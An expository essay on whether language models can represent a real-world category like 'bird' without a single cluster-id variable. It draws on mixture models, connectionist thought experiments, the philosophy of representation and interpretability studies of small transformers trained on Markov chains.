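# Whether a Language Model Represents a Real-World Category Without a Single Variable for It

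## Clusters, hidden labels and the inside of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible continuation of a text. These models answer questions about birds, contracts and diseases as though they contained something corresponding to those categories. Yet researchers often find no single component whose value records whether the thing under discussion belongs to the category. Whether a model can still represent the category, and how anyone could establish that it does, are questions for statistics and the psychology of concepts as much as for interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Answering them requires some background in how statisticians treat groups with hidden labels and how a language model works.

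### Properties that go together

The properties of birds go together reliably. An animal with a beak, as Tversky and Hemenway point out, also tends to have wings, fly, eat worms and build nests. We can find groups like this only because some properties occur together more often than others. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, set out to show that properties in the real world do cluster in this way. They had 200 students list the attributes of named objects, with 20 students to each name and a little over a minute per object. They kept the attributes that at least six students listed, then made only the corrections that seven other students all agreed on. Birds had 14 attributes in common, vehicles had one and furniture had none, although chairs, tables and lamps taken separately averaged seven. So the things an ordinary word refers to may cluster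 very little.

Those numbers measure the attributes people list, which may differ from the attributes the objects have. As a check, two more participants each described 20 pictures of birds, and every attribute on the corrected list appeared again, so the lists probably don't only reflect how people store the word "bird". Rosch and colleagues still left open how much the clusters depend on the observer. A fish specialist might find separate clusters for trout and salmon where students found only fish. Rosch's later *Principles of Categorization* ties the claim to a perceiver. Given someone who can perceive feathers, fur and wings, it is a fact about the perceived world that wings occur with feathers more than with fur.

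We can also picture each item as a point in a space with one axis for each property, so that the item's properties are its coordinates. Sparrows, robins and pigeons lie close together, penguins are some way off, and toasters are much farther away. A cluster is a dense region surrounded by sparser space.

### The hidden label

A mixture model describes the same situation by way of how the items might have arisen. Each item comes about in two steps: first a draw of a hidden cluster z, then a draw of properties x typical of that cluster. The probability of seeing the properties x is therefore

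p(x) = Σ_z p(z) p(x | z),

a sum over all the clusters, each weighted by how common it is. Here z is the cluster-id variable, the one quantity whose value says which cluster an item belongs to. It does not appear in the data. As *Goodness-of-fit testing of the distribution of posterior classification probabilities* (2025) explains, the observed properties follow a mixture precisely because the class variable behind them goes unobserved.

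In the simplest mixture models, the properties are independent of one another once z is fixed. Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, illustrates this in *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes* (2008) with five properties of people: speaking a language, wearing clothes, having ten digits, having red blood and being vulnerable to hemlock. Each is evidence about the others, and the rest remain informative after one is learned, since something that wears no clothes but talks is still probably a person with red blood. Once we know it is human, though, whether it wears clothes is little further evidence about its blood. The single variable "human" accounts for all or nearly all of the correlations among the properties.

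Suppose there are two equally common kinds of object, A and B, and five yes-or-no properties. Each property of an object matches its kind with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Somebody inspects four properties and finds that three point to A and one to B. A property that points to A is nine times as probable on an A object as on a B object (0.9 against 0.1), so it multiplies the odds of A by nine. A property that points to B divides them by nine. The odds start even, so after four properties they are 9 × 9 × 9 ÷ 9, or 81 to 1. The probability of A given the observations, which statisticians call the posterior, is therefore 81/82, or 0.988. The unseen fifth property will point to A with probability 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or 0.89.

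For example, kind A could be "bird" and the object a penguin, which has feathers and a beak and lays eggs but does not fly. On these invented numbers, someone who had not yet seen its sides should give a probability of 0.89 that it has wings.

It is often convenient to assign each item outright to its most probable cluster. *Robust model-based clustering via mixtures of multivariate pseudo-Voigt distributions* (2026) gives this as the standard rule for dividing up a data set, and treats the posterior itself as the measure of how uncertain the assignment is. How much the rule throws away depends on the evidence:

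| Observed so far | Odds, A to B | Posterior of A | Chance that an unseen property is A-like | The same, after committing to the likelier kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One property, A-like | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| One A-like, one B-like | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 or 0.10, arbitrarily |
| Three A-like, one B-like | 81 to 1 | 0.988 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Four A-like | 6,561 to 1 | 0.9998 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

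With strong evidence the commitment costs almost nothing. With balanced evidence it turns an honest "don't know" into a confident guess.

Two features of this calculation matter for neural networks. First, taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so every A-like property adds about 2.2 to the log-odds and every B-like property subtracts 2.2. The evidence about the hidden kind is then a weighted sum of the observations, which is a basic operation in neural networks. Yudkowsky notes that a network unit with the right weights and an S-shaped response computes the posterior exactly. Second, the prediction doesn't require computing z. Five yes-or-no properties allow only 32 patterns, so a table of how often each occurs is enough. Objects with the four observed values make up 3.69 percent of the total, and those that also have an A-like fifth property make up 3.285 percent. Dividing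 the second figure by the first again gives 0.89.

The example took the probabilities as given. In practice statisticians estimate them, and they can do so without any labelled items. Scrucca, Saqr and colleagues (2023), in *An introduction and tutorial to model-based clustering in education*, describe the usual procedure, the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts with a guess at what each cluster looks like and computes every item's posterior from that guess. It then re-estimates the clusters, counting each item towards each cluster in proportion to that posterior, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. Analysts usually don't know the number of clusters either, so they choose it by fitting models with different numbers of clusters and comparing them.

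Real categories are less tidy than kinds A and B. Feathers are far better evidence for "bird" than flight is, since bats and most insects fly too. Properties are also not quite independent within the category: birds that cannot fly are more likely than other birds to be heavy. In *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) trace the simple picture of separate categories and independent properties to the psychologist John Anderson's 1991 theory of human categorization, in which people form categories to predict properties they have not observed. They keep the independence but arrange the categories in a hierarchy, as sparrows are a kind of bird and birds are a kind of animal. Their program matched human answers in classic experiments at least as well as Anderson's model did. But it also used a different learning objective,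 so the result does not show that the hierarchy made the difference.

### Which clusters are the real ones

So far "cluster" has meant either a dense region or a component of a mixture, and the two don't always match. *Mixture model modal clustering* (2016) contrasts two rival approaches, one that equates clusters with the components of a fitted mixture and one that equates them with peaks of density separated by valleys. Two equally common bell curves of the same width merge into a single peak when their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart, so two components can make one dense region. Scrucca and colleagues mention that mixtures of bell curves can approximate any continuous density as closely as one likes. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a mixture's components are separate kinds of thing.

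Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that no definition will settle which clusters are true, because people cluster things for different purposes. Even a real hidden variable need not produce clusters in the data. For example, the answers to an attitude survey may show no trace of the respondents' sex. Biologists often define a species by which animals can breed with each other, but for a long time they had to infer species from what the animals looked like, and somebody had to decide how appearance bears on the ability to interbreed.

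Which category a thing belongs to also depends on what else exists. *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace* (thingspace being the space of all properties of things) describes a thought experiment that adds an imaginary family of finned animals, the "panguens", to the world. Most are mammals, some differ from penguins only in a few anatomical details, and all can breed with penguins. Penguins now belong with the panguens rather than at the edge of the birds, even though the penguins themselves have not changed. A test of whether a model has the category "bird" must therefore specify which items and which properties determine the category.

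### What a language model consists of

Most language models use a design called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a form suited to studying how it works inside. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The paper calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and had up to tens of thousands in the large models of 2021. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

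The model alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens' vectors into the current token's vector. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token's vector separately. They compute many weighted sums of its entries and pass each sum through a simple nonlinear function. Each weighted sum, together with its function, is called a neuron. After the last layer, the model converts the current token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

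Without the layers, the model could learn only which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In the sentence "It had feathers and a beak, and it laid its eggs in a", the word "feathers" can make "nest" more probable only because attention carries information from "feathers" to the end of the sentence.

The numbers a network computes at one layer for one token are its activation. The most obvious way to examine an activation is neuron by neuron. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, uses the term "local view" for the idea that single neurons stand for single concepts, and observes that some neurons do seem to work this way but many have no clear meaning of their own. The alternative is a distributed representation, in which many neurons jointly carry each concept and each neuron takes part in many concepts. One then has to treat the activation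 as a whole, as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

In such a space, the natural thing to look for is a direction, a fixed vector w along which some quantity varies. One reads the quantity from an activation h by computing the weighted sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … over all the entries. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. In the residual stream, individual entries have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire space, along with the matrices that connect it to the layers, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect a single entry to represent "bird".

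Representing a quantity may also take several directions, which together span a subspace. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, Chris Olah considers days of the week. If a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would suggest one continuous feature with more than one dimension rather than seven separate features. He adds that researchers interested in one fixed property, such as "it is Tuesday", can still look for it along a single direction. The space can hold more of these directions than it has dimensions if they overlap somewhat, which is called superposition.

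The model learns these directions in training, and no programmer specifies them. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them only to predict the next token. At each position in the training text, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The adjustments lower the average penalty over an enormous amount of text.

That text contains no cluster labels giving the value of z for each passage. The word "bird" occurs often, but a word is one more observed property, like a mention of feathers. Discussions of badminton use it to mean the shuttlecock, and a long description of puffins may never use it. Even the sentence "a penguin is a bird" enters training only as tokens to predict. Developers usually train a model further on answers that people or other models have graded, but those grades measure the quality of whole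 answers and do not supply the missing labels.

### Three clusters called "bird"

In discussions of language models, "the bird cluster" can mean three things. Two are external clusters, which exist whether or not anyone trains a model. One consists of the birds themselves, animals whose properties go together, and the other consists of texts about birds, whose words go together. These two clusters have different contents. The texts include phoenixes and recipes for plucked chickens, and they often leave out what everyone takes for granted, such as a sparrow having two legs. A model trained on text alone learns about birds only through these descriptions, so where the descriptions are skewed, a model that captured them perfectly would be wrong about birds.

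The third is a cluster of activations. If we run a thousand sentences through a model and record the activation at the last token of each, we get a thousand points. These may well form clusters, but the clusters can follow the language of the sentence, its grammar or its final word. Sentences about birds could be scattered among the rest, with no gap around them, even if a weighted sum of the activation's entries still told them apart. A tight cluster of bird sentences may also reflect only that they all end in the token "bird".

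## Stating the claim: what "represents" can mean without a label

A system can predict the properties of birds from one another without having any part that stands for "bird". Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Neural Categories* (2008) with two small networks. Each is given a few properties of an object on an imaginary conveyor belt and has to predict the rest. The typical "blegg" is blue, egg-shaped and furred, glows in the dark and contains vanadium. The typical "rube" is red, cube-shaped and smooth, does not glow and contains palladium.

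### Two networks for bleggs and rubes

Network 1 has one unit for each of the five properties and a link between every two units. A positive activation means the blegg-like value of the property, and a negative one means the rube-like value. The network learns by Hebb's rule, which strengthens the link between two units when they are often active together. After the network has trained on enough bleggs and rubes, blue supports furred, furred supports egg-shaped, and so on for all ten links.

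Now suppose an object is furred and egg-shaped but reddish purple, which sets the color unit to −2/3. Nobody has checked whether it glows or what it contains. The units for those two properties receive positive signals from shape and texture and negative ones from color, and they also act on each other. The activations change and then settle with both units strongly positive. The network has predicted that the object glows and contains vanadium, although none of its units stands for "blegg". The blegg pattern is an attractor, which means that nearby states move towards it.

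Network 2 has a sixth, central unit, and each property is linked only to that unit. Activation flows from the observed properties into the central unit and out to the unobserved ones. This is the mixture model drawn as a network, with the central unit as the hidden label z. Network 2 produces its answer in a single pass, whereas Network 1 can take a long time to settle or oscillate without settling. Network 1 may also count the same evidence twice, because a suspected glow makes vanadium more likely, which then makes a glow more likely.

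Network 1 also needs many more links than Network 2 when there are many properties. For N properties, Network 1 needs N(N − 1)/2 links and Network 2 needs N. With five properties, that is ten links versus five, and with a thousand, it is 499,500 versus 1,000.

Network 1's extra links let it represent exceptions. Suppose that red objects never glow, even though red furred objects are usually blegg-like in every other way. Network 1 can express this with a very strong direct link between color and glow. In Network 2, color affects the glow only through the central unit, so once fur and shape have pushed that unit to "blegg", the network predicts a glow. Yudkowsky thought this a small loss, since we rarely meet an animal halfway between a cat and a dog. Either network would need additional units to represent a case where sea-blue color and a spheroid shape each point strongly to vanadium but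 together always mean palladium.

Yudkowsky guessed that brains are closer to Network 2, which is fast and uses few resources. In the comments, one later reader thought the cortex was more like a sparsely connected Network 1, and added that artificial networks had moved the same way since the 2015 paper on ResNets, deep networks in which each layer only slightly alters its input. The residual stream of a transformer is additive in the same way. Another reader expected to find both designs in one brain. Someone who sees a sliver of the label on a drinks can probably thinks "Coke can" first and guesses the hidden side from that, but the same person knows that a battered hot-pink Mercedes is odd without having a category for it. These are informal opinions, but language models could plausibly have a mixed design too, in which case a result about one category might not hold for another.

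### Removing the label from the equations

The two designs are more closely related than the drawings suggest. Let each property x_i equal +1 if it is blegg-like and −1 if it is rube-like, and let z be +1 for a blegg and −1 for a rube. A weight w_i expresses how strongly property i goes with the label. Network 2 then corresponds to the model

p(x, z) ∝ exp(z · Σ_i w_i x_i),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If we write s for the weighted sum Σ_i w_i x_i, the probability of the properties alone is the sum over the two possible labels:

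p(x) ∝ exp(s) + exp(−s) = 2 cosh(s).

The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, is a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero, so a combination of properties is probable when most of them point the same way, in either direction. The label z no longer appears, but every combination of properties has exactly the same probability as before, so every prediction of one property from the others is also unchanged.

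To see where the links of Network 1 come from, take the logarithm and expand it:

log cosh(s) = s²/2 − s⁴/12 + …

Squaring s gives the terms w_i² x_i², which are constant because x_i² is always 1, and the cross terms 2 w_i w_j x_i x_j. Up to second order, then,

log p(x) ≈ constant + Σ_{i<j} w_i w_j x_i x_j.

This network has no label, but it has a link of strength w_i w_j between every pair of properties. Fur supports an egg shape because both go with being a blegg.

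In such a network, unit i receives a total input of w_i · Σ_{j≠i} w_j x_j from the other units. The sum is the evidence for "blegg" from every property except unit i's own, and w_i scales it. So every unit receives evidence for the label, but no unit receives all of it.

The expansion is accurate only when the weights are small. In the earlier example of kinds A and B, where properties match their kind with probability 0.9, every weight is about 1.1, and that is too large. Here is the probability that the fifth property is A-like once somebody has observed the other four:

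| Observed | Exact, label summed out | Pairwise links of strength w_i w_j | Pairwise links refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two A-like, two B-like | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three A-like, one B-like | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Four A-like | 0.90 | 0.9999 | 0.93 |

The exact value can never rise above 0.90, because each A-like property is missing from a tenth of A objects. Links of strength w_i w_j can exceed this limit because they count the four observations as separate reasons to expect the fifth property, when all four are evidence about the object's kind. The last column uses weaker links, of about 0.32 instead of 1.2, chosen so that any two properties agree as often as they do in the exact model. This removes most of the overconfidence but makes the network's predictions not confident enough when the evidence is mixed. No choice of links gets all the rows right, since the exact formula also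 contains products of four properties. The problem nearly disappears when the properties are weaker evidence of kind. If each property matched the object's kind with probability 0.6, the links w_i w_j would give 0.58 after four A-like observations, and the exact value would be 0.57.

A model can therefore lose its label and stay just as accurate if it can compute something more complicated than pairwise links. A language model can do this because it has many layers of nonlinear units.

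The log-odds of the label can also still be computed after the removal. They are a weighted sum of the properties, here 2s, and anyone who knows the weights can work them out for any object, with or without a network. Being able to compute "blegg" from a network's activations therefore proves little, since the activations may only have preserved the inputs. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* raises the same worry about whether a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, has interpreted the representation or just learned the task itself.

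A stronger claim would be that the network computes s on the way to its predictions. It could do so by adding up the evidence and then applying cosh. But it could also use a stored table of the 32 patterns and never compute s. Both methods would give identical predictions, so we cannot tell from the predictions which one the network uses.

### The chess program's queen

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a similar case in "A Cure for the Common Code?" (1977). A chess programmer complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The description is useful because opponents can usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program, at any level of detail, amounts to the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

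Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways a system could contain information like this without representing it. One is the order in which a program does things. A program for finding faults in circuits might check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, the power supply must be working, although nothing in the program's memory records this. Similarly, a chess program might bring its queen out too early because it checks the least valuable pieces first and moves on to the next piece whenever it finds no sufficiently aggressive move. Few opening moves are aggressive, so it soon reaches the queen.

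Information can also lie partly in the surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, then a right" lead to a particular house, but nobody could work out the address from them without consulting a map or walking the route. Similarly, a chess program might have a poor plan for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit in much the same way each time, until only the queen can protect the knights. The program then brings its queen out early, and this move results as much from the opponents' play as from the program.

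The program might even contain an instruction to move the queen early. Cummins argues that executing a rule is different from representing it, just as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it without representing a rule about stretching. He treats information as knowledge or belief only if the system can use it as a premise in reasoning and assess it against evidence. The chess program can do this with its record of the current position but not with the instruction.

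By that standard, the links of Network 1 don't represent "blegg" either, since they are what the network executes. The pattern the units settle into is a better candidate, because it differs between bleggs and rubes and a larger system could read and act on it.

The case of the directions is the most worrying for language models. People who write prompts know about birds, and a prompt that mentions feathers and a beak already contains much of the correlation that the category is supposed to explain. A model that had learned only which words appear alongside "feathers" would seem to have the category until someone described a bird without the usual words.

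### Networks without separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if a network stores everything it has learned across the same set of weights, no single item in it can be the cause of anything. They are writing about beliefs rather than categories. They observe that in everyday psychology, a belief is a separate item with its own meaning and effects. A person can forget where the car keys are without forgetting anything else. When Inspector Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, he may be relying on his belief that the village hotel is closed, his belief that the morning train no longer runs, or both, and people ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which of these he relied on.

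To show a system without such items, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, on 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have legs". It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. They then trained Network B on the same statements plus "fish have eggs". In an older kind of model, with a labelled node for each statement, the new statement would have added one node. Networks A and B instead differed in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the new statement. Every weight helped to store many statements. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's information about fur played a part in a particular answer. They argued that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs, but they left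 open whether it does.

Network A's training also included the statement that dogs have legs but nothing about whether cats do, and the network correctly accepted "cats have legs". This one answer is not enough to show whether it had grouped cats with dogs. It may have done so because both have fur, paws and fleas in its training data. It could not have taken the grouping from the animals' input codes, since the codes for dogs, cats and fish all differ from one another in four of eight digits. But the code for "legs" differs from the code for "fleas" in only two digits, and the network had learned that cats have fleas, so the similarity between those two codes might explain the answer without any grouping of animals.

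Ramsey and colleagues concede that their argument would be seriously undermined if someone discovered that a network encodes each statement separately in some hidden way. For example, a word processor may scatter a sentence across many memory addresses, but someone who knows the system can still delete just that sentence. They thought it was up to their critics to show that networks do anything similar. That was reasonable in 1990, but researchers now have methods for looking for such encodings.

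They also consider the proposal that a statement's encoding is the pattern it produces on the hidden units. For "dogs have fur", the four hidden units of Network A take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. They reply that beliefs last for years, whereas the pattern is there only while the network processes the statement. This is a fair objection for beliefs but a much weaker one for categories. When a model treats the animal under discussion as a bird, it is in a temporary state, so we should expect the pattern to be temporary too.

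In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), Frances Egan objects to the inference from "no separate part" to "no causal role". She points out that it assumes a representation must be a distinct piece of the network to have effects, and that Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for this assumption. Sciences often treat something as a single cause even though it isn't a distinct unit in a lower-level science. For example, geneticists can say that one gene causes sickle cell anemia even if the chemical structure that realizes the gene has no distinct role in biochemistry. Egan also cites Forster and Saidel's very simple distributed network, in which one can add or delete a single representation.

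The philosopher Andy Clark gives a different reply, which uses a test instead of searching for a part. A belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, objects that the test fails when there are several sufficient causes. Suppose Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly imply that the train belief played no role. The same problem arises in experiments on language models. If a model can reach "lays eggs" by two routes, blocking the one it used may not change the output, because the model can use the other.

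### Conditions for calling a state a representation

Machine learning researchers often call any activation inside a network a representation, so it is trivially true that a model has representations. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes a stricter standard, with three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and ways to test them. Harding divides a model into an upstream part, which turns the input into an activation, and a downstream part, which turns the activation into an output. The conditions apply to the activations the model produces over a range of inputs for some task.

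The activations must first carry information about the property. In symbols, the mutual information

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

must be high enough, where Z is the property, h is the activation and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. A probe that predicts the property accurately on inputs outside its training set guarantees a minimum value. On its own this asks for very little, for the reason that applied to the log-odds of "blegg": the text of the prompt carries at least as much information about birds as any activation that the model computes from it.

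The model must also use the information. Harding would test this by altering the activation so that it carries less information about the property, without changing anything else, and checking whether the model does worse at its task. Reducing the information is hard because nobody knows exactly how the downstream part of the model decodes it. Harding therefore requires the alteration to make the property harder to decode for every accurate probe that is a plausible stand-in for that part, for instance every sufficiently simple linear probe. Leaving everything else unchanged is also hard because one activation carries information about many properties, so weakening the information about "bird" may also weaken the information about "animal" or "small".

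Finally, it must be possible for the activation to misrepresent the property. Harding requires this because we want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Suppose a model reads a description of a bat and predicts that the animal lays eggs. If the description produced the activation that descriptions of birds normally produce, and the downstream part of the model responded as it would to a bird, then the model misrepresented the bat as a bird. That explains the error and predicts others, such as saying that the bat builds a nest or has feathers. A mere correlation between activations and birds would give us no grounds for calling the activation mistaken.

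Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behavior. The conditions don't require that error be possible. Behavior is robust if small changes in the circumstances don't upset it. Yetman deliberately avoids the word "successful", because someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost but is still using a map. The fourth condition excludes accidental information. The map also carries information about the ink in stock at the printing works, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing the traveller does with the map depends on that information.

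Yetman takes no position on whether language models represent the world or only features of text. So a state could meet all four conditions without settling whether the model represents birds or texts about birds.

A state may also represent something broader than its name suggests. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish sensitivity from specificity, using the Golden Gate Bridge as an example. A component is sensitive to the bridge if it becomes active whenever the bridge comes up, but a component for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also pass that test. A component is specific to the bridge if it becomes strongly active only when the bridge comes up. They add that even a sensitive and specific component might merely correlate with the bridge, because any model that learns to predict the output of a complex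 process will contain quantities that correlate with parts of that process. A component for "bird" should therefore not become strongly active for bats or aeroplanes, and it should also have effects.

The thing that has these effects need not be a component. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that one network can hold content in several ways: in its weights, in directions, or in the distances between activations. A distance represents something only if the network performs an operation that depends on it. Attention layers perform such operations, since they compare the vectors of different tokens. If a model's activations for "robin" and "sparrow" are close together, that closeness represents a similarity between the birds only if a later step uses it.

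### Five claims about a model and a category

Someone who reports that a model represents the category "bird" could mean at least five things. They appear here in order of how much they commit the speaker to:

| Claim | What it means for "bird" | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves as if it had the category | It predicts wings, eggs and nests from other bird-like properties, in unfamiliar wording too | The predictions fail once the usual words are missing |
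| The category is readable | A simple readout of the activations separates birds from other things in new sentences | Only a very powerful readout succeeds, or none does |
| The category has a stable form | The same pattern or arrangement of activations marks birds across topics, wordings and languages | Each kind of text needs its own readout |
| The model uses the category | Altering that pattern alters what the model predicts about the animal, in the way the category implies | Alterations do nothing, even with backup routes blocked, or have unrelated effects |
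| The category sits in one place | One neuron, direction or other component carries it, and the model's predictions about birds run through that component | Many parts share the work, and none carries the category alone |

The order is not strictly logical. A model might use information about birds but encode it differently in legal texts and in children's stories, so the category would be in use without having a stable form. Harding's information condition belongs with readability, and the use condition belongs with use. The possibility of error applies to both together, because showing that the model has mistaken a bat for a bird requires both a readable state and its effects.

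If a model has no cluster-id variable, only the claim that it represents the category in one place is false. Network 1 shows that the other four claims can still hold. It predicts the properties of bleggs, and a weighted sum of its five units gives the label. It settles into much the same pattern for different typical bleggs, and forcing several units to their rube-like values moves the others toward theirs. The weighted sum defines a direction in the space of activations, but that direction is not a cluster-id variable inside the network, because the person reading the label computes the sum. Each unit receives only its own incomplete version of the sum, and the remaining units still work if any single unit is removed.

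Failing to find a cluster-id variable is even weaker evidence, because the variable may exist in a form nobody has looked for. Its absence also does not support the other four claims, because a model that knows nothing about birds would lack the variable too.

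## When training makes a network form the category

Researchers don't know the hidden labels behind ordinary text, so they can't check directly whether a language model has inferred them. They can avoid this problem by choosing the clusters themselves, generating sequences from them, and training a small transformer on the sequences without the labels. Because they know how the sequences were generated, they can compute the correct posterior at every position and compare the network's activations with it.

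### Identifying the cluster or counting

Suppose each training sequence records the rolls of one of two equally common loaded dice. Die A shows a six half the time, and die B does so a tenth of the time. A new sequence begins with three sixes and one other number. One way to predict the next roll is to infer which die is being rolled. The four rolls have probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 with die A and 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009 with die B, so the posterior probability of die A is 0.986 and the chance of another six is 0.49. Another way is to count the sixes. Three of the four rolls were sixes, so the estimated chance of another is 0.75, or 0.67 after adding one imaginary six and one imaginary non-six to correct for the small sample.

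If the die really is A, identification comes much closer to the true chance of 0.5. But suppose a new die shows a six 80 percent of the time. After 100 rolls and 80 sixes, counting gives 0.79, while identification still gives 0.50 because A is the closest of the known dice. Identification needs less text than counting, but it only works for clusters whose habits are already stored in the weights, while counting works for any cluster.

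A language model can also use both methods. It could infer from "feathers" and "beak" that a passage is about a bird, then predict "nest" from what it learned in training. In a long article about an invented animal that always hums after eating, it could predict "hums" after "eating" without needing a category, because "hums" followed "eating" earlier in the article.

### Four phases in a small transformer

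Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, investigated which method a network learns. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict each next state in sequences from Markov chains, where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, so a table of 100 transition probabilities described it. They drew K such tables at random, kept them fixed, and generated each training sequence from one of the K chains. The transformer received only the states, so the chain's identity was a hidden label with K possible values.

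They compared the network's predictions with those of four ideal predictors, on sequences from the training chains and from new ones:

| | From how often each state occurs | From which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Predicts each state in proportion to its frequency so far | Predicts whatever has followed the current state so far |
| Identifying | Works out the chain from state frequencies, then uses its stored table | Works out the chain from pairs of neighboring states, then uses its stored table |

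Early in training, the network counted state frequencies at almost every K. With few chains, it then began to identify the chain from state frequencies, and gradually switched to identifying it from pairs of states. With many chains, it abruptly switched to counting pairs, and could then also predict sequences from new chains. With an intermediate number of chains, it counted pairs for a time and later switched to identifying the chain, which lowered its error on the training chains but does not work for new ones.

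To find the parts responsible, Gibson and colleagues took one connection between components at a time, replaced the vector passing along it with its average over many sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. They found that pair counting relies on a known mechanism called an induction head. The first attention layer copies the preceding state into each position. The second then attends to the positions whose copied state matches the current one and averages the states there. If the current state is 4, and earlier 4s led twice to 7 and once to 2, the network gives 7 a probability of about two thirds. This doesn't require identifying which chain produced the sequence.

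Identification relies on a different circuit. The first attention layer again fetches the previous state, but the first MLP now turns each pair of neighboring states into a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and the second MLP combines the average with the current state s_n to make the prediction:

φ_n = (1/n) Σ_i λ(s_{i−1}, s_i),  prediction = ψ(s_n, φ_n).

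Averaging is a sensible way to collect evidence about the chain, because the log-probability of a sequence under a given chain is, apart from the starting state, the sum of the log-probabilities of its transitions. If λ listed the log-probability of a transition under each of the K chains, then n times φ_n would contain the evidence for every chain. Evidence adds up the same way in the example of kinds A and B, with properties in place of pairs of states. The actual network had only 64 dimensions, so it couldn't give each chain its own entry when there were more than 64. The network also needed the MLP, because a purely linear λ would add one vector for the first state of a pair and another for the second, and the average would preserve how often each state occurs but not which state follows which.

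Gibson and colleagues call φ a task vector, where the task is to predict sequences from one particular chain. To test its role, they ran the network on a sequence from one chain while inserting the φ from another chain's sequence. The network kept the first sequence's current state but used the second chain's table to predict what would follow.

### A label or a record of the text

φ might contain a compressed posterior over the chains, or it might contain a compressed record of how often each pair of states has occurred, from which the second MLP infers the chain. This swap can't distinguish between the two possibilities because it would have the same effect in both cases.

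To decide between them, Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to read either the chain's identity or the pair statistics from φ. A raw comparison would be misleading, since someone who knows the chain also knows roughly how often each pair occurs, and vice versa. They therefore constructed two reference points for each target: vectors optimized to carry that target, and vectors optimized to carry the other one. The score was

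(loss from φ − loss from vectors made for this target) ÷ (loss from vectors made for the other target − loss from vectors made for this target).

A score of 0 means that φ is as good as a vector made for the purpose, and a score of 1 means it is no better than one that carries the information incidentally. For pair statistics, the score was above 1 in every network tested. For chain identity, it was below 1 as long as K was not too large for the network's width. The results for smaller sets of chains are therefore good evidence that the network represents a posterior over chains, rather than only preserving its input. With larger sets, neither target scored below 1, so it is less clear what φ represents.

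The test was necessary because a vector can summarize the text and control the predictions without representing a category. Gibson and colleagues trained a simplified network that had the same circuit but no induction head. They gave φ about 100 dimensions, enough for a full transition table, and used a very large number of training chains. The network then predicted new chains almost as well as an ideal pair counter. Since the network had no stored table to retrieve for a new chain, φ must have contained the transition statistics themselves.

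### How many clusters a network learns to identify

Two thresholds separated the outcomes in these experiments. Below about 94 chains, the network learned to identify chains without forming an induction head. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to a race between memorizing the chains and forming an induction head. An induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorizing takes longer when there are more. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets more weight in the output and therefore larger updates, and the other stops improving. They trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the random starting weights, and each network either formed an induction head early or never formed one during the run. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled the threshold without changing what the network could compute. Feeding the true chain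 identity to the second MLP, which sped up memorizing, raised the threshold about tenfold.

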